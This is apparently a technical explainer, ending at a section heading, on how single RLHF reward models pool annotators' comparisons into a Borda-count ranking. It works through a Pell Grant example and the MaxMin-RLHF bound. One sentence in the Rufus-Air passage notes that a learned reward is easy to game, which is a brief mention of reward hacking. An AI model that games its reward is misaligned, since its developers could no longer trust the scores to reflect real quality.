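# Single reward models in RLHF and the loss of minority preferences

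## How many people's comparisons become one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. People compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method. By 2023 it was the main way to fine-tune chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude before release.

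A single reward model combines many people's comparisons into one score. This does little harm when those people want roughly the same thing. But a group whose preferences differ from those of most raters may contribute its share of the data and still have almost no effect on the finished model.

### Comparisons, reward model, policy

In the first step, the language model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. The standard record contains the prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻, but nothing about the person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the model learning from it. When developers merge many people's comparisons anonymously, each annotator's identity becomes hidden context. For each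 pair of responses, A and B, the only information left about the population is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B. Most of the methods surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) take only these probabilities as input.

In the second step developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response to a prompt one number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

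P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all the records. The formula suits one person who wavers. Applied to a crowd, it gives the same answer for two very different situations: one in which everybody picks A four times out of five, and one in which four people in five always pick A and the fifth always picks B.

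The third step trains the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy at this stage, meaning the probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model as it stood before this step, and the KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved away from it. The penalty has a practical job: without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsense. If training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a closed form:

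π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by a small β stretches every gap in reward before the exponential applies. (Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of this weight, so in their formulas a large β pushes hard.)

### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high-school students through college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This omission slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the information to see how they could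 afford college.

The paper suggests 80% as a possible share of high-income users. The calculation that follows is an illustration built on that figure and is not the paper's own. It assumes that every high-income student votes against mentioning the grant and every low-income student votes for it. Let d be the reward for mentioning the grant minus the reward for not mentioning it. The average loss per comparison is then

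−0.2 log σ(d) − 0.8 log σ(−d)

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.2, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.2, which gives d = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. The minority's 20% share can still be recovered at this point by applying σ to −1.39.

If a policy mentions the grant half the time before training, the odds of a mention after training are e^(−1.39/β), or (1/4)^(1/β). At β = 1, the grant comes up 20% of the time. At β = 0.5, it comes up about 6% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are (1/4)^10, roughly one in a million. The votes and the reward model are the same in all three cases. Starting with a higher rate of mentions barely helps at β = 0.1, where even a model that began by mentioning the grant nine times in ten would end below one in a hundred thousand. This example illustrates a warning from Halpern and colleagues that strong optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor when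 the reward model is fitted. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, so the figures show the direction and steepness of the effect but are not forecasts for any particular chatbot.

Even at β = 1, a low-income student hears about the grant only one time in five, because the mentions don't depend on who needs them. The exception is a student who writes about family income in the prompt. The reward model takes the prompt as input, so its fitted score can differ for that conversation. The loss therefore falls on needs that people don't state, perhaps because they have never heard of the thing they need.

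The comparisons also leave out how much each student cares. Suppose, again for illustration, that mentioning the grant has a value of −1 for a high-income student, who finds it a small distraction, and +10 for a low-income student, while leaving it out has a value of 0 for both. The expected utility of mentioning it, which is the average benefit over all students, is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. Mentioning it has the higher expected utility whenever the benefit to each low-income student exceeds 4, but the votes would be the same whether that benefit were 3, 10 or 10,000. Casper and colleagues give a similar case with a single evaluator. Responses of type A always have a value of 1 to the evaluator, while those of type B have a value of 10 on 40% of examples and seem worthless on the rest. Comparisons favour A, although B is worth 4 on average. One can object that the −1 and +10 put different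 people's gains and losses on one scale, which nobody knows how to do. But counting votes also involves a judgment about stakes, since it gives every preference the same weight.

The reward model reflects the 20% only if developers fit it to the raw votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict and discard the split as noise. If five randomly chosen students judged each pair and the data recorded only the majority verdict, the grant would win about 6% of the pairs instead of 20%, and its share would shrink towards zero with larger panels. Most of the minority's preference would then be lost before policy training starts, and adjusting β could not restore it.

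### What Casper and colleagues claim

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They class as fundamental the problem that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." Their argument starts from the standard formalism, in which one human has one reward function, and feedback depends on that human, the example and random noise. When many people give the feedback, this formalism can only treat their differences as noise. As a result, they write, when preferences differ "the majority wins", which may disadvantage under-represented groups.

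Three papers cited as evidence that people differ report that annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. In the Pell Grant population, two randomly chosen students agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people would also agree 68% of the time if everyone wanted the same thing but made a mistake on one comparison in five. An agreement rate therefore cannot distinguish lasting differences in preference from careless mistakes, and only lasting differences involve a minority whose preferences could be neglected. A 2018 study by Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, also cited, is more relevant because it found distinct clusters in human feedback. So is a 2016 proof by Zhibing Zhao and colleagues that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of several reward functions without further context. If the proof is right, collecting more anonymous comparisons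 will not reveal which groups are in the data.

In the worked example, "the majority wins" is accurate when β is small or when developers take majority votes first. At β = 1, the outcome is proportional. The phrase is even less accurate with more than two possible responses, because the reward model ranks them by Borda count (the average share of comparisons each one wins), which can differ from the majority's ranking.

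Choosing who makes the comparisons is a separate problem, which Casper and colleagues consider tractable. OpenAI had reported that about half its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were between 25 and 34 years old, so a group can be large among users and small among raters. The college chatbot also has this problem, since its customers are disproportionately rich. Better recruitment would help, but the minority's preference could still be mostly lost. If low-income students cast 45% of the votes, a policy trained at β = 0.1 that started out equally likely to mention or omit the grant would end up mentioning it only 12% of the time.

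Casper and colleagues qualify their headline claim in the appendix. Their only reason for calling the problem of a diverse society fundamental is the word "Trivial", and they add that it is a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular. They likewise write in the main text that modelling evaluators separately, or combining their views more carefully, can ease the majority-rule problem, but that no such technique can align one system to groups whose views conflict. They compare this with democracies, which also fail to satisfy everyone but tend to be more acceptable than the alternatives. They would ask whether people could accept the way RLHF combines preferences.

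That concession is correct for real conflicts, where any answer must disappoint somebody, but it applies to fewer cases than it might appear to. The students in the Pell Grant case are hardly in conflict. A chatbot could mention the grant only to those who need it, or to everyone, which would add one unneeded sentence for the rest. They clash only because one score has to settle one answer for all of them. RLHF is still distinctive in settling the matter without anyone having decided how. This lends some support to the paper's modest request that companies disclose the loss function behind their reward model and how they modelled disagreement, for instance as noise.

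### How far training still works this way

Laboratories' own documents show that they still use human preferences to train leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and says crowd workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data, and Google uses nearly the same words for its open model Gemma 4. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to its "grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean human raters, AI judges or automatic tests. None of these statements establishes whether one reward model pools everybody's choices. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, an outside review, also lists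 Google's methods of acquiring training data, which would include human annotation, as "Not disclosed".

Published recipes are more explicit, and they still use a single reward model but give it a smaller role. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage recipe from Amazon. It starts with supervised training, moves to mathematics and coding, where the reward depends on checks such as whether the answer is right, and then to instruction following and tool use. RLHF, which the team uses for what they call open-ended quality, where no such check exists, comes last because a learned reward is especially easy to game. The team collected no new human judgments. They scored every response with an existing open Bradley-Terry reward model, so they inherited whatever compromise between people that model contains.

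The last stage changed the model most in creative writing, where tastes plausibly differ a good deal. On a benchmark of open-ended prompts, its win rate rose from 39% to 53% on creative writing and from 83% to 89% on hard prompts. An AI judge decided those wins, so the gain shows movement towards one judge's taste but does not show whose tastes lost out. Checkable rewards have taken over tasks such as proofs, where minority preferences were seldom at stake because a valid proof is valid for everyone. The learned score still governs advice, tone and what to leave out of an answer.

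AI feedback has replaced some human labels, but reward models are still fitted the same way. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train Bradley-Terry reward models on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and on mixtures of these with labels from a Gemini model. They list "subjective preferences" alongside spam and bot-written responses as reasons such data are heterogeneous. To address this, they learn a weight for each comparison based on how much it helps the reward model on a small, curated target set. This seems sensible for coding questions, but where values differ, it would presumably favour people who agree with whoever made the target set.

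Newer reward models write out their reasons before they choose, which could in principle let them represent more than one point of view, but their training can still reward only one verdict. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one that names the differences between two responses, turns the important ones into criteria and then gives a verdict. The training reward is zero unless the verdict matches the one "ground-truth" label attached to the pair, so a well-argued case for the other response gets no reward, even if a fifth of the population would have made the same case.

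Written criteria change more. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, gives the usual formula for a reward based on a rubric, or list of criteria:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Each cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for college advice had four equally weighted criteria, including whether the answer covers aid for low-income students. Leaving out the Pell Grant and all similar aid would then lower the reward by a quarter of its maximum, no matter how few students had voted to see it. A minority's need can therefore affect the reward without winning any comparisons, provided that someone includes it in the rubric and gives it enough weight. Constitutions such as Anthropic's also specify general criteria. Halpern and colleagues point out that they still involve an aggregation problem,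 because a constitution combines many people's principles, and someone must use discretion when those principles conflict.

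## What the pooled reward model computes: a Borda count

When there are only two possible responses, a pooled reward model gives the higher score to the one with more votes. But training data usually cover many possible responses to a prompt, and one response may narrowly beat every rival while another beats some by a wide margin and loses to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks responses in such cases by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France. This rule sometimes overrides the preference of a minority, as in the Pell Grant example, and sometimes that of a majority.

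### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

The proof needs a formal version of hidden context. Let u(a, z) be the value of option a to an annotator in context z, which the reward model never receives. Besides the annotator's identity, z can stand for the day of the week, a momentary lapse, or the instructions the annotator was following, since some datasets mix judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. In each context the annotator picks the option with the higher u and splits ties evenly. Averaging over all contexts gives p(a, b), the share of comparisons in which a beats b. The Borda count of a is its average share against all n options:

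BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

The sum includes a itself, which counts as a tie worth 1/2. Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that a has a higher fitted reward than b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

The proof starts from the point where the loss is lowest. There, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to the loss, which gives one equation for each option:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The right-hand side is the number of wins a would collect if it met every option once, and the left-hand side is the number the model predicts. The fitted model must therefore match every option's total, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left-hand side is the same function for every option, f(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r(b)), evaluated at that option's reward. Since f increases with t, an option with more wins must have a higher reward.

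Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², so that a solution always exists. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalty only adds a multiple of r(a) to the left-hand side. The left-hand side still increases with r(a), so the ranking stays the same.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Early versions assumed each competitor had one true strength. A 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues came close to the modern form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to people who disagree.

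The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each option any score. Real training satisfies none of these exactly. Language models usually write fresh responses for each comparison, so a given response may appear only once, and the reward model has to generalise from similar ones. The model also uses the same parameters to score every response, so changing one score can change others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that a reward function restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse, which a true Borda count never does.

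The theorem still predicted the outcome well in a small experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half the annotators and nothing to the other half, so its expected utility was still its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from expected utility. By the definition above, option 0.79 has a Borda count of 0.89 and option 0.9 has a Borda count of only 0.5, although option 0.9 is worth more on average.

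### How a majority's favourite can lose

The proof of the paper's Proposition 3.3 uses an example with three options. The table shows how much each part of the population values each option.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

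Option a beats both b and c by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest expected utility. But b beats c by 90 to 10, which raises b's average win rate to 65%, above a's 60%. The reward model therefore ranks b first.

Solving the three equations numerically, a step the paper does not take, gives rewards of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. The model predicts that a beats b 46% of the time, a beats c 74% and b beats c 76%. Each prediction is wrong by about 14 percentage points, but the predicted win rates for each option still add up to the correct total. If a policy started with the three options equally likely and reached the exact optimum at β = 0.1, it would choose b about 81% of the time.

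Pooling favours the minority here. The 40% who get nothing from option a rank it last, and the reward model also scores b above a. When b is chosen over a, each member of the majority loses 7 units of value and each member of the minority gains 2.5 on average. A pooled reward model therefore does not always favour the majority, even when the majority also has more at stake, contrary to Casper and colleagues' statement that "the majority wins".

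Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. Critics complain that it therefore favours bland options. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, expect RLHF both to dilute a large group's strong preferences and to smooth away rare but important ones. They infer this from voting theory and do not measure it in trained models.

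Borda count makes it easier for a minority to block an option than to obtain one, so which failure occurs depends on what the minority wants. A minority that objects to the majority's favourite can do well if most other people rank a compromise second. A minority that needs something most people would rather skip, such as information about the Pell Grant, has no such compromise.

### How the choice of options changes the result

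If developers remove c from the example, a beats b by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their preference between a and b and c was never close to winning.

This happens because a Borda count treats the number of options ranked between two others as a measure of how far apart they are. The 30% who rank b first put c between b and a, so they favour b over a by two places. The 10% who rank c first favour b over a by one place. Together, these groups add 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 in b's favour. The other 60% rank c last and favour a over b by one place, which adds 0.6 in a's favour, so b beats a. Without c, every voter's preference between a and b spans one place, and a wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

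Even a much smaller minority could prevail if the comparisons include enough poor options. Suppose 80% of people rank a first, b second and some poor options below them, while 20% rank b first, the poor options next and a last. Then a wins if there are two poor options, but b wins if there are four.

The ranking also depends on how often each option appears. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for responses drawn independently from any distribution, with each opponent weighted by how often it comes up. In the three-option example, b leads only if c makes up more than a quarter of the responses drawn. Suppose the language model also produced two paraphrases of b that everyone liked as much as the original. If all five responses were equally common, c's share would drop from a third to a fifth and a would overtake b.

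Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way and demonstrated it with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions and retrained the model, it scored descriptions about art highest. They caution that they built this example to show the problem and that it does not measure how often duplicates matter in practice.

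Their proposed correction gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. With this correction, the rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same when the copies were added. However, someone still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance, and two answers that look alike to most people may differ in a sentence that a minority needs.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to cases where the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. This happens on Arena, which oversamples new and highly ranked chatbots but ranks them with the same kind of Bradley-Terry fit.

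Gölz and colleagues also construct a case in which nearly all the comparisons involve a popular option c that the language model almost never produces. The rewards of a and b therefore depend mainly on how each does against c. Option b does slightly better against c because a tiny minority loves it, although the large majority prefers a to b. A limit on how far training can move the policy rules out switching to c, so the policy settles on b. Average utility ends up far below what a would have provided. The minority wins because of how the developers collected the data, not because anyone judged its needs to be greater.

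### Why strength of preference is lost

Proposition 3.5 of Siththaranjan and colleagues describes what each person contributes to the total:

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))]

Here F_z(u(a, z)) is the percentile of option a among all the options, judged in context z, with ties counted as half. Expected utility averages the values themselves, while the Borda count first converts them to percentiles. With three options and no ties, a person's favourite contributes 5/6, the middle option 1/2 and the last 1/6, however strongly that person feels. When a person's values roughly follow a bell curve, percentiles change little at either extreme, so very good and very bad options count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

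A better fitting method cannot recover this information from the comparisons alone. The proof of Theorem 3.4 uses two populations and two options. Option a is worth 0 to everyone in both. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its expected utility is 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its expected utility is −1. In both populations, half the people prefer a and half prefer b, so collecting more comparisons would not tell the populations apart. A method that always gives the same output for the same data must give the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

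Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar limit for choosing between whole models. Comparisons do not show whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. To measure this, they collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses. These judgments capture strength of preference, but low-income students might offer little for information about the Pell Grant only because they have little money.

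The result is less bleak if people choose more reliably when more is at stake. Theorem 3.4 assumes that they always pick the option they prefer, however slight the preference. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1, so the frequency of a choice partly reflects the strength of the preference. They measure a method by its "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers.

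Suppose a person would pick the worst possible option over the best one 1% of the time. With unlimited data and no limit on how far training moves the policy, their formulas imply that the Borda winner provides at least 18% of the best option's average utility. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee more than about 43% when there are many options.

The population behind that 43% limit contains a small minority that cares intensely about one option and not at all about the others. Everyone else gets a little value from each of the other options and none from the minority's. The sizes of the two groups balance so that every pair of options splits 50–50, which makes the option the minority needs look the same as the others.

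Pooling preserves the order of expected utilities under the conditions Siththaranjan and colleagues give in Theorem 3.2. The deviations of people's values from each option's average must be independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option. A technical condition is that small differences between two deviations must be possible. A higher average can then only improve an option's chances against any third option, so Borda count and expected utility rank the options in the same order.

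The three-option example breaks these conditions because deviations for a are +4 or −6, while everyone values c at exactly 2. Lasting groups tend to break them too. Independence means you can't use a person's unusual liking for one response to predict what else they like, but a student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant probably also wants to hear about application fee waivers. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about careless mistakes and one-off quirks than about the disagreements that define a minority.

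Simply maximising expected utility would give full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A small group of fanatics could outweigh everybody else if its members cared enough, or said they did. Percentiles prevent this by limiting how much any one person can add to an option's score. But they also limit the weight of the low-income students' strong preference, which reflects a real need, and developers cannot distinguish these students from the fanatics using comparisons alone.

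### Why annotators may misreport

Even when each person's influence is limited, people can gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Voting theorists have long known this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive.

In the three-option example, the 60% who want a could claim to prefer c to b, which would lower b's average without lowering a's. If slightly more than a tenth of all annotators did this, a would overtake b. If the whole 60% did it, b would fall to 0.40 and c would rise to 0.53, just behind a at 0.57. A few more false votes for c could then make it win, even though only 10% of people rank it first.

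To misreport successfully, annotators need some idea of how others will vote and which options are serious rivals. A single annotator in a large anonymous pool has little power because each person supplies only a small share of the records, but organised groups have more.

Keeping each person's data separate would show who wants what, but it can also give a dishonest individual more influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that keep the data separate and shows that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the policy chosen by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

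Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any method that removes every incentive to lie can do k times worse than the best policy in average welfare. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. They propose taking a median of the labellers' estimated preferences, which leaves only a small incentive to lie. This guarantee requires that each labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies well, and that policies can gain on one relevant feature without having to lose on another.

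## The impossibility theorem and the measured loss for minorities

The Borda count theorem describes how a pooled reward model ranks responses, but it doesn't quantify how much a particular group loses. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their theorem, which they call an impossibility result, gives a lower bound on the loss to a group with distinctive preferences when a policy is trained on pooled comparisons.

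### What the theorem states

The population consists of groups, labelled u. Group u supplies a share η(u) of the feedback, and p_u is the share of its members who prefer response A to response B. The pooled data then contain a weighted average:

p = Σ_u η(u) p_u

To measure how far apart two groups i and j are, Chakraborty and colleagues use the total variation distance:

TV(p_i, p_j) = ½ Σ_z |p_i(z) − p_j(z)|

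The sum runs over the outcomes z. A single comparison has only two outcomes, so the distance is the difference between the two groups in the share who prefer a given answer. Suppose that 90% of low-income students and 10% of high-income students prefer an answer that mentions the Pell Grant. (The original example uses unanimous groups, which would need infinite rewards.) The distance between the groups is 0.8. If 80% of students have high incomes, the pooled share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is 0.64 away from the minority's share and 0.16 away from the majority's.

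Lemma 1 turns this into a statement about rewards. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = φ · ψ(x, y), where ψ is a list of numbers describing the response and φ is a list of weights. With unlimited data, fitting the pooled comparisons gives weights φ*, and fitting group u's comparisons alone gives φ_u. The lemma is

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

D is an upper limit on the length of ψ. The quantity ε measures how much further group u is from some reference group j than any other group is:

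ε = TV(p_u, p_j) − max_{k≠u} TV(p_k, p_j)

The lemma requires ε to be positive. With two groups, ε is simply the distance between them.

For the students, the single feature could equal 1 if the answer mentions the grant and 0 if it does not, so that D = 1. The bound is then 0.8 × 0.8/4 = 0.16 for the minority and 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04 for the majority, four times larger for the minority but above zero for both. The reward for a mention is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for the minority, −2.20 for the majority and −1.05 in the pooled model. The actual mismatches are therefore far larger than the bounds, at 3.24 for the minority and 1.15 for the majority. Part of this gap is avoidable, because the proof uses 2 as the maximum slope of σ, although the slope never exceeds 1/4. Using 1/4 would make the bound eight times stronger.

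Theorem 1 extends the argument to the policy. The alignment gap is how much worse the pooled policy does than a policy trained for group u alone, judged by group u's own reward minus the KL penalty. The theorem states that

gap(u) ≥ λ ε(1 − η(u)) / (64 β² L D²)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and L is 1/c, where c is the lowest probability that the policies give to any response. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix ΨᵀΨ is λ, where Ψ lists the features of every response. If the features are linearly dependent, for instance because one is always double another, λ and the bound are both zero.

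### What the proof supports

An exact formula for the gap makes the theorem easier to judge. It is not in the paper, but it follows from the closed form for the optimal policy. If π_u is the best policy for group u, then any other policy π has

gap(u) = β · KL(π ‖ π_u)

The right-hand side is zero only when the two policies are identical. Two groups with different ideal policies therefore cannot both have a gap of zero under one policy, however developers train it. This limit also applies to the policy Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which maximises the reward of the worst-served group. Casper and colleagues had already acknowledged this point.

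Pooling affects how the groups share the loss. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to mention the grant or omit it. At β = 1, pooled training leads it to mention the grant 26% of the time, which leaves a gap of 1.16 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority. A chatbot that mentioned the grant half the time would have a gap of 0.51 for each group. At β = 0.1, pooled training leaves the minority with a gap of 2.20 and the majority with almost none.

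The printed bound contains an algebraic mistake. The proof in Appendix E shows that the gap is at least some multiple of ‖φ* − φ_u‖², then substitutes the bound from Lemma 1. Squaring that bound gives ε²(1 − η(u))²/16D², but Chakraborty and colleagues square only the denominator, 4D. Since ε(1 − η(u)) is less than 1, squaring it would have made it smaller, so the theorem states a larger minimum gap than the proof supports.

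The printed bound is false for groups that barely differ. If 50.05% of the minority and 49.95% of the majority prefer a mention, with the same single feature, the same starting policy and β = 1, the bound is about five times the true gap. Restoring the square makes the minority's bound in an 80:20 population sixteen times the majority's instead of four times.

The same appendix has two smaller errors. L should also be squared, and the proof drops the constant that makes a policy's probabilities add up to 1. Without that constant, adding the same amount to every reward would seem to change the policy, which it does not. Two readers, credited in the acknowledgements, found a bug in an earlier proof of Lemma 1. These errors affect the size of the guaranteed loss, but the exact formula still gives a positive gap whenever the pooled policy differs from a group's ideal.

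The group that the proof calls the minority need not be small. The proof takes the two groups that are furthest apart and defines the minority as whichever is further from the remaining groups. For example, if three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population, and 90%, 30% and 20% of their members respectively prefer response A, the 60% group is the minority. Lemma 1 also gives its strongest guarantee of harm for that group, with ε(1 − η(u)) equal to 0.24, compared with 0.09 for the 10% group and no guarantee for the middle group. But the pooled share preferring A is 65%, which is closest to the largest group's share and furthest from the smallest group's.

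Lemma 1 also depends on one Bradley-Terry model reproducing the weighted average p exactly. This is possible with two options unless the vote is unanimous, but generally impossible with three or more, as the earlier three-option example showed. The numerical bound therefore does not follow in most realistic cases. A weaker conclusion still holds if there are two groups, each follows its own Bradley-Terry model, pairs are drawn uniformly and rewards can take any value. The pooled rewards must then differ from both groups' rewards, because the fitted rewards must match each option's total wins and the pooled totals differ from both groups' totals.

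### Experiments with simulated groups

In experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues also found larger losses than the theorem guarantees. In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They simulated a population in which 80% always chose the more positive text, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and the other 20% always chose the shorter one. After standard RLHF on the combined data, the model's reviews were very positive but did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity.

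The two groups' preferences were compatible, since a review can be both short and positive, and a model trained with the paper's own method wrote such reviews. The majority had no particular view on length, so among equally positive reviews, the minority's votes should have led the reward model to score shorter ones higher. The loss in this experiment was therefore avoidable, and it resembles the Pell Grant case more than the conflict in the theorem.

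The second experiment measured the reward model directly. GPT-4 played two groups of users. One wanted answers an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other, answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and tested how often the reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column is a new calculation, the average of the two accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training data.

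| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.689 |

Most of the minority's loss appears once the ratio reaches 2:1, when the minority is still a third of the users. By 10:1 the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A shortage of data could explain a fall to 50%, but a fall below that means the model has learned preferences that conflict with the minority's. The differences between the last two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each group had only ten test users and the paper gives no margins of error.

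A developer who tested the reward model on users drawn in the same proportions as the training data would have missed the problem, because overall accuracy would have been 0.689 at 10:1, slightly better than at 1:1. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an extreme hypothetical case in which two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Averaged over both groups, the model's total variation distance from the population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

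Later simulations produced similar gaps between majority and minority users. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on two benchmarks of simulated users. On Personal-LLM, it predicted 88% of the majority's choices and 57% of the minority's. On DSP, where users differ in the style of answer they like, the figures were 79% and 31%.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) followed what happens during training. They propose a remedy called Group Distributional Preference Optimization, but first test Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward for each response, based on how much more likely the response has become since training began. The reward margin is the preferred response's implied reward minus the rejected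 one's, so it should rise as the model learns a preference.

They built their data from opinion surveys in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, used GPT-3.5 to write the dialogue, and trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. Margins rose on examples where the preferred response expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling where it expressed the least common one.

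A negative margin comes partly from how Yao and colleagues built the data. They drew preferred responses in proportion to how many people held each opinion, and rejected responses at random. If each opinion was equally likely to be the rejected one, then opinion i is preferred to opinion j in a share s_i/(s_i + s_j) of comparisons between the two, where s_i is the share of people who hold opinion i. This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward ln s_i, so a rare opinion has a negative margin against a common one even when the reward model fits the data perfectly.

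Yao and colleagues' more telling measurement is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the survey's, which is zero when the two match. For Pythia on the American data, it was 0.122 after ordinary supervised training and 0.352 after DPO. DPO also increased the distance for the other model and in the other two countries.

The closed form for the optimal policy predicts this direction. On one survey question about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people thought it was doing a "somewhat good job" and 8% a "very bad job". A model that began by matching the survey and reached the exact optimum at β = 1 would give each answer a probability proportional to the square of its share, or about 81% and 1.7% for these two. In Yao and colleagues' printed example, the DPO-trained model instead answered "about right", which was not one of the survey's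 options.

### Tests on real annotators

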